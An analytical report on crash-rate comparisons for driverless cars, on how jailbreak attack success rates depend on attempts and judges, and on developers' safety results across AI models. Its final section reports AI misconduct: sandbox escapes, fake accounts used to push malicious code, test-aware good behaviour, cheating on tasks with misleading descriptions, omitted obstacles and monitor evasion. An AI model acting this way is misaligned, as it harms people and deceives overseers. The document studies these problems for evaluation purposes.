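In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to find out how many of the reported crashes were comparable to those that human drivers report to the police. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The study covers July 2021 to December 2024, so the 2025 change does not affect it.

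The researchers began with 1,692 records and removed updates and duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or there had been no real crash, as when a parking gate arm hit a car. They excluded two more because the descriptions were incomplete, which left 736.

Three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the total, as possibly reportable.

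| Developer | Crashes analysed | Possibly reportable to police | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

About 35% of Cruise's reports therefore covered crashes that an ordinary driver might have reported, compared with about 18% of Waymo's. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

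Cruise's cars may have had harder collisions, or Cruise may have reported fewer trivial ones. If both developers' crashes were equally serious, Cruise would have had to leave out about 60% of its minor contacts to produce these figures. Faster roads don't seem to explain the difference. Among the possibly reportable crashes without a human driver, 88% of Cruise's were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 48% of Waymo's. The study cannot determine which explanation is right, so it is unclear how far Cruise's count can be trusted.

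Developers also fill in the federal form differently. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that Waymo recorded the driver of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other developers combined. Tows are also a misleading measure of damage. In Jang's data, which run to 2026, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Developers often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged, so a developer with a cautious recovery policy will report more of the crashes that NHTSA requires developers to report within five days.

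### Why only Waymo could be given a rate

Waymo had 488 of the analysed crashes and Cruise had 141, but Waymo may have driven more. No federal rule requires developers to publish their driverless mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but others publish little or none. Cruise had 41 possibly reportable crashes without a human driver. Its crash rate would equal Waymo's if it drove 32 million driverless miles, and would be about the same as a human driver's if it drove 10 million.

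Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The human average weights each city by how much people drive there, whereas Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix. This difference hardly distorted the result, though it could have, as case mix does with hospitals' death ratios. At the human rate for each city, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles. It had 64, which is 67% fewer.

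The result also depends on which crashes Teoh and colleagues considered too minor to report. Jang had an AI model apply a similar test to crashes from the same years, and it classified 26.8% of them as possibly reportable, compared with their 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 61% below that of human drivers. The difference would disappear only if Teoh and colleagues were wrong about 140 or so of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they considered too minor.

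The study is less informative about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have been involved in only about one, and would have had none about a third of the time.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which made it possible to include every developer without knowing its mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. An engineer or regulator can use this comparison to see where self-driving cars differ from people, but not how often they crash, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

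### Human drivers as a fixed standard

Comparing one developer with human drivers avoids differences between developers' reports, but researchers still have to calculate the human rate from police records and traffic estimates. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) make fifteen recommendations for such studies in *RAVE Checklist* (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). The group came from universities, insurers and industry, and included Waymo researchers and two of the three people who wrote the Institute's study.

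Crash rates being compared have to come from matching places and road types. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Goodall examined a claim that a more automated group of cars had a 43% lower crash rate than a less automated one. After he controlled for the share of driving on freeways, the difference was only 10%. Driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways during the Institute's study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures.

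Comparisons must also match crashes by severity, because police records omit most scrapes, whereas the old federal rules required developers to report them. Goodall (2023) concluded in *Comparability of Automated Vehicle Crash Databases* that crash rates from different databases might be directly comparable only after substantial filtering and adjustment, "if at all".

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the human crash rate in police records by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national average, and the true share may differ between cities. The unreported share is even less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's safety page gives NHTSA's estimate for these crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and using the higher figure instead of the lower one would raise the corrected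 human rate by about a third. Teoh and colleagues avoided this correction by removing minor crashes from Waymo's data.

Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for a developer's vehicles and for human drivers. According to Waymo's page, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A developer counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its figure with the rate of 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about 75% more dangerous.

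The checklist recommends crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash don't mean equal reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, but going from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter. The same reasoning applies to California's old disengagement figures.

Researchers must also decide which human drivers to compare automated vehicles with. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. A car that only matches the average is therefore worse than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both standards legitimate but say that beating the average does not make a car "safe".

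This standard can change even when people drive no differently. In the Institute's data, the police recorded about 1% fewer human crashes in Phoenix in 2024 than in 2023. But the government's estimate of miles driven there fell by 18%, possibly because of an error or a change in reporting, so the human crash rate seemed to rise by 22%. The researchers checked that such jumps did not alter their main result, but someone comparing Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix from year to year could still have mistaken this one for an improvement in Waymo's safety.

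### The Institute's 68% and Waymo's 82%

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. This is higher than the Institute's 68% mainly because the Institute's figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%.

The two injury results are close, but they come from very different rates.

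| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars (Institute) | Human drivers (Institute) | Reduction | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.36 | 82% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.75 | 78% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All locations | 0.28 | 1.51 | 81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

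Overall, Waymo's calculation includes about two and a half times as many injury crashes as the Institute's, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. Waymo counts any alleged injury in a crash with one of its cars, while the Institute left out crashes too minor for a police report, including some in which people complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction it calculates would be 74% instead of 82%.

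San Francisco shows how much the choice of area matters. Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers there is more than five times the Institute's. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places.

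Waymo's method is the better match in principle. The Institute's method is simpler, and Waymo did not design it, although it still relies on Waymo's reports and mileage. The Institute's results for individual cities are based on only seven Waymo crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles. A regulator could reasonably conclude from both analyses that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets, but should not use either to decide which city Waymo has the greatest advantage in.

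Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. In 31 of the Institute's 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that, among more severe crashes, empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in the share that injured someone. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less common. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the whole reduction.

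Waymo's 82% reduction covers only surface streets, so it is not evidence about the freeways from which California barred its driverless cars in November 2026. The figure also combines all the driving to date, so a recent change in the crash rate may have little effect on it. Waymo reported the 82% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at more than 220 million. If the cars had crashed twice as often in the latest 51 million miles as before, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to 79%.

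Waymo says it combines periods because smaller samples give less certain results. But at its average rate, 51 million miles would produce about 34 injury crashes, and a rise to 68 would be hard to attribute to chance. Waymo publishes enough data for others to separate the latest crashes and miles from earlier ones, and a regulator interested in trends should do so.

### Proposals for compulsory mileage

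Crash rates for other developers are hard to calculate, mainly because developers don't have to publish their mileage. Those with good results have more reason to publish their mileage, so the published rates may make the industry look safer than it is. A developer could also stop publishing if its results got worse.

IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April to require monthly mileage for each location. Teoh and colleagues also want developers to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. IIHS's other requests include a single main record for each crash, standard codes for damage and crash type, and a ban on withholding entire descriptions. Researchers could then calculate rates directly from the data. They now have to read every description, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow.

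NHTSA declined in May to add mileage to the order, saying that this would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it could ask for mileage when it investigated a particular developer. Asking at that point is adequate for investigating a suspected defect. But an unusually high crash rate can itself be a reason to investigate, and NHTSA can't notice one without mileage. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate planned rule would identify measures for tracking the safety of self-driving cars, according to the regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB).

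The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), opposes continuing the order in its current form. It says NHTSA underestimates the work involved because companies must review every crash they hear about, not just those they report. It wants to end reporting for Level 2 cars, which will soon be most new cars, and for self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. It also wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and prohibit separate state and local reporting requirements.

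The Alliance complains in its letter that the data are of limited use for analysis without the number of vehicles or miles, which is also an argument for collecting mileage. It does not object to reporting mileage as such. The burden would be small for operators of driverless fleets, which know how far their cars travel and already have to report it to California. It would be larger for manufacturers of Level 2 cars, because private owners drive them and the manufacturer would need to know when the system was on.

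If developers had to report their mileage, each one's crash rate could be compared with that of human drivers, but this would not be enough to rank developers fairly. Someone would still have to separate Cruise's serious crashes from its minor ones by the same method used for Waymo's. Comparing two developers' reductions in crash rates relative to human drivers would also have the same weakness as comparing two hospitals' death ratios, because each reduction would reflect the developer's own mix of cities and roads.

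## Success rates of attacks on AI models

Testers of AI models can choose the situations and put every model through the same ones. This removes the differences in exposure and case mix that spoil comparisons of crash figures, which depend on where developers choose to run their cars. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that they get a model to carry out, under a stated way of counting success. But two rates for the same model can differ greatly, depending on how many attempts the testers make and how they decide whether an attempt has worked.

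### How testers build the rate

Testers begin with a list of harmful requests, typically between 50 and a few hundred, such as a request for help creating a phishing website. They send each request to the model, either as written or with an alteration, called a jailbreak, meant to get past the model's refusals. A judge then marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. A judge can be a person, but a test may produce tens of thousands of answers, so most judges are programs. The simplest programs look for phrases of refusal and count any answer without one as a success. More elaborate ones are AI models that read the request and the answer and follow written instructions about what counts as harmful.

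Finally, the testers calculate the attack success rate, which is normally the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose they make ten attempts at each of 100 goals, succeeding once on each of ten goals and never on the other 90. Only 1% of the 1,000 answers are harmful, but the testers may report a rate of 10%, because they count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

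Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. "Conceptual coherence" requires the quantities behind the rates to be the same in kind, so that comparing them would make sense even with perfect measurement. "Measurement validity" requires the rates to measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

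### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example of failing the first condition is a published study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on a model and 31% for another, and concluded that the first was more effective. For the 31% figure, the researchers judged one answer to each request. For the 89% figure, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring program to pick the one most likely to count as a success.

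If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 attempts, which is enough to count as a success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated another study's test on one model, sending each plain request 50 times gave a success rate of 83%. The best of the original study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

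The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while another always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, attacks succeed on 1% of requests to the first model and 5% to the second. With 392 attempts, they succeed on 98% for the first and still 5% for the second. The single-attempt rates are relevant to users who ask once, and the 392-attempt rates to an attacker who can automate requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports a real reversal of this kind, but between attack methods on one model rather than between models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, advises against combining single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates into one measure of robustness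 unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

Measuring success over many attempts can also hide a developer's progress. If a new version halves the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% on every request, the best-of-392 rate falls only from 99.96% to 98%, a drop that hardly anyone would notice.

Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, the measured attack success rate against a perfectly safe model will be about 98% when each request is tried 392 times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small open model. When they sent each request once, all three of their judges gave a success rate of 0%. When they sent each one 100 times, a search for refusal phrases gave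 a rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80% and an AI judge 50%. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent. The researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%, so much of the rise was real, but more than half of the 100% rate from the phrase search was not. Llama 2 is old, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but anyone testing a current model can make the same choices of judge and number of attempts.

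### Requests that are not harmful

The second condition can fail before a judge reads any answer, if the requests do not test what they are supposed to. One study used ten requests that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and reported success rates above 80% against two of the company's models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the requests with the rules and found that complying would clearly have broken the rules for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

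If a test counts answers to harmless questions about election campaigns as successful attacks, a model that answers them may be helpful rather than unsafe. This affects trends too, because a developer could lower its attack success rate by training the next version to refuse those questions. That would change the model's behavior without making anyone safer.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the figures

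For a test with one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, the share of requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and corresponds to the capture rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful.

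In their example, systems A and B have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each system follow from two equations. Because half of the answers are harmful, the judge's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR is 0.6. The measured rate is (TPR + FPR) ÷ 2, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. The table also includes a later version of B with a true rate of 0.30.

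| | TPR | FPR | True rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| B, first version | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| B, second version | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48 |

The judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. After B improves, it is much safer than A but still scores slightly worse. B's true attack success rate would have to fall below about 0.27 for it to score as safer than A.

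B's own trend has the right direction. Its measured rate falls by 0.12, which is 60% of the true fall of 0.20. If the judge's error rates stay the same, subtracting one version's measured rate from the other's gives

measured change = (TPR − FPR) × true change,

and here TPR − FPR is 0.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the same relation as a straight line with this slope. The slope is lower than the TPR because a safer model gives more harmless answers, each of which the judge may mark wrongly. In percentage terms the understatement is worse, with a measured fall of 20% against a true fall of 40%.

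A fixed limit on the measured success rate would be stricter for B than for A. If the limit were 0.25, A would meet it with a true rate of 0.15, but B would exceed it even if it never gave a harmful answer, because its measured rate would still be 0.30.

Judges make different mistakes about different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of Anthropic's model Claude 2.1 in which two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour for a harmful answer. The researchers rarely saw this mistake with other models.

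### When a developer's own trend fails

The defence of B's trend assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes about both versions. If it doesn't, the measured rate can rise while the true rate falls, as it would if A and B were the old and new versions of one model. The true rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, and the measured rate would rise from 0.46 to 0.48.

Replacing the judge is the simplest way to change a reported attack success rate without changing the model, but new instructions for the same judge can be enough. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 requests and had a single AI model judge them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The harmful rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer that changed the wording between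 two versions of its model could therefore report a fall of nearly two-thirds even if both versions gave the same answers.

Rankings in the same experiment were steadier than the rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every wording of the judge's instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or joint lowest. GLM-5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine wordings and better under two. A common judge with known instructions can thus separate models that are far apart, but a trend measured with two different sets of instructions may be worthless. Most of the instability came from requests about copyright, where the harmful rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang did not have people label the answers, so the experiment shows how much the results vary with the wording but not which wording is most accurate.

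A trend can also mislead when the judge stays the same but the new version writes differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had an AI model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the answers were rewritten to read like stories, one widely used judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. It would have marked 39 answers as harmful instead of 55, an apparent improvement of 29% with no change in harm. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference, and one of the four judges missed no more harm in any of the styles. A developer therefore has to test its own judge to know whether a change of style would distort its trend.

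Two judges can disagree about which of two models from the same developer is safer. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that followed fixed rules scored an attack as successful on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge scored it as successful on 64% and 36%. If each judge's error rates had been the same for both models, and each judge was better than guessing, both would have ranked the models in the same order, apart from chance variation.

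*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. With plain requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's answers to 58% on another's. These accuracies are lower than an ordinary test would give, because people labelled only answers that an earlier judge had marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. But differences in a judge's accuracy between models can distort comparisons, and its accuracy may differ in the same way between old and new versions of one model.

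Changing the requests breaks a trend, as a change in case mix does, because the new requests may be easier or harder to refuse. Keeping the same requests doesn't guarantee a valid trend either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a development team that adds the test's contents to the training data for the next version of its model. The requests, the judge and the counting are unchanged, but the new score no longer shows how the model would respond to requests it has not seen. A developer can guard against this by keeping some requests secret from its training teams, but it then has to satisfy outsiders that the secret requests have not changed.

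The same group had earlier taken a stricter view of trends. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on testing systems by attacking them, warned that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The two conditions in the group's later paper allow more comparisons. A developer's trend can meet them more easily than a ranking can, because the developer controls the requests, the number of attempts and the judge. But controlling the judge is not enough if nobody measures its errors on the new version.

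### Unstable judges in an automated scanner

Companies increasingly run these tests with vulnerability scanners, programs that send a model thousands of attacks and report a success rate for each category. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the results of Garak, a popular open-source scanner, depend on the judge. About four-fifths of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as looking for particular words.

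The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and saved about 23,000 answers. They then scored these answers with both the built-in judges and an AI judge. In 22 of the 25 categories, the verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers, the researchers' threshold for calling a category unstable. In six categories, they differed on more than half.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, so a second AI model independently checked the answers in the 22 unstable categories. The built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with it 89% of the time. The built-in judges were more accurate in four categories. The judge added uncertainty of up to 33 percentage points in either direction to a success rate, depending on the category.

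These accuracies depend on how good the checking model was. The first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the checking model on 93%. This is reassuring for large differences, such as 72% versus 89%, but one person's labels are weak evidence for small ones. In ten of the 14 disagreements, the checking model labelled the answer harmful and the author did not.

If a judge treats different models alike, its errors largely cancel when someone compares them, which supports both trends and rankings. The uncertainty depended mainly on the category of attack and was much the same for all three models, which seems to suggest that the judge did treat them alike. But the researchers calculated the uncertainty from the judge's overall accuracy, which is not enough to show this. The judge was 80% accurate on both A and B, so this method would have given each the same margin of 20 points,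 yet their measured rates differed by 14 points when their true rates were equal.

Using an AI judge in place of the built-in judges in the few categories where it helped most raised accuracy from 72% to 82%, for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing all the built-in judges cost $5.25 and gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly less than the 89.9% from replacing 17 of them. A developer that upgrades its scanner this way gets more accurate attack success rates but can't compare them directly with its earlier ones.

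### Repairing the comparison

A developer that changes judges can still compare the old and new versions of its model if it has saved the old version's answers, because the new judge can mark both sets. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that faults in attack success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. Marking old answers again doesn't help if the new version's style leads the judge to mark its answers wrongly.

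Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, instead of a single figure. They also want testers to send the plain requests as many times as the altered ones, to separate the effect of a jailbreak from that of asking again. Zhang suggests publishing the judge's exact instructions and the range of results under several wordings of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes testing only with requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited in this way leaves out harms that are hard to recognise.

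Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. With error rates for each model, testers can also solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For B's second version this gives (0.48 − 0.30) ÷ 0.6, or 0.30, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction and estimates the error rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled.

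Estimating the error rates on one model and using them for all can be worse than making no correction, though testers may do it because people's time is expensive. If testers applied A's error rates to B's first version, its corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.6, or 0.73, and the false gap between A and B would grow from 14 percentage points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order, using biology questions instead of harmful requests. One model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates put the models almost level, which was still about 5 points from the truth. The margin of error was more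 than 50 points either way, because the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for one of the models. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models. Reusing error rates can also distort a trend within one developer, if it measures the judge's errors on one version of a model and applies them to the next.

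People can label a new set of answers for each version, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose they label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each of B's two versions. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone would then put a margin of about 14 points on the corrected change between versions. A sample of this size could confirm B's fall of 20 points, but not a fall of 10.

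## AI developers' results from one model to the next

AI developers usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran before release, with each new model. Most cards compare the model with earlier ones from the same developer. The developer controls how it runs and scores these tests, so it can use the same method for each model. But it also decides which tests to run and publish, and newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

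### Anthropic's sandbox test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Only approved organisations can use it. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tested whether its models would stay inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

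| Model | Released in 2026 | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

Chance cannot explain the drop after Mythos 5. Even with only 30 scenarios per model, 39% would be about 12 of them and 3.1% about one, and equally safe models would hardly ever differ by that much. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is far too small to show by itself that either model is safer, since Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to confirm a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

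The models were trained differently, although the developer, the kind of sandbox and the behaviour counted stayed the same. Opus is also a separate line of models, so these are not three versions of one product. Anthropic had a strong reason to train against this sort of behaviour. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Correcting a known fault is an improvement, but if the training scenarios resembled the test, the 3.1% is weak evidence of how the model would behave in situations that invite misconduct in other ways.

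Rates of harmful behavior also fell in another of Anthropic's own assessments, though they were much higher. Severely harmful actions occurred in roughly 80% of simulation runs with an earlier Mythos model and about 30% with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Such percentages depend on how strongly the scenarios tempt a model to misbehave, so none of those given here estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

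### How recognising a test can create a false improvement

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be under test. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rate mixes two kinds of behaviour:

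measured rate = (share of runs with suspicion × rate with suspicion) + (share without × rate without).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 40% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 10% of test runs, the measured rate of misbehavior is 36.2%. If its successor behaves identically in both situations but suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the measured rate is 5.8%. The system card would show an 84% fall in misbehavior, but users would be no safer, because the successor still misbehaves just as often when it does not suspect a test.

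Awareness of being tested probably does not account for Anthropic's whole drop from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise did so as often as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to produce that drop. The 96% from AISI's test makes that possible, but Anthropic's own behavioural audit makes it look unlikely. In the audit, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. A score of at least 6 out of 10 means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. At 43%, awareness could explain less than half of the drop.

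Neither figure comes from the sandbox scenarios, so neither settles the question. The average may also be misleading, because awareness varies with the type of scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test. The report gives a higher share for scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, which are the scenarios whose results matter most.

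The blogger cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher writing as peralice (2026), shows how one might estimate this. The researcher gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

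| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions | 40% | 87% |

The newer model cheated less in both columns, so awareness of the added line does not explain all of the improvement, but it does explain why a moderate improvement looked huge. Even the 40% may be too high, since Fable 5.2 could have guessed that it was in a test even without the line. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a wider set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. It described some of its solutions so misleadingly that peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms.

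Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. AISI's researchers rebuilt the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A successor that made this mistake more often might attack more in tests without being more dangerous outside them. However, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against excusing bad behaviour on this ground. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Their advice gives bad results more weight than good ones, because misbehaviour is still a fault when a model suspects a simulation, while good behaviour may not last once the suspicion is gone.

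XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in such tests because of their training or because they recognized they were being evaluated. A regulator could accept the measured improvement and still not know which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's mixed results

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares the company's November models with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Scores were about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

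That second result could distort other figures. If two models each meet 100 obstacles, and the older one mentions 90 and the newer one 70, a count of failures based on their own reports would fall by 22% even though the work failed just as often. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This helps programmers who use Codex, but not necessarily businesses that run the model in other software. The system card, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

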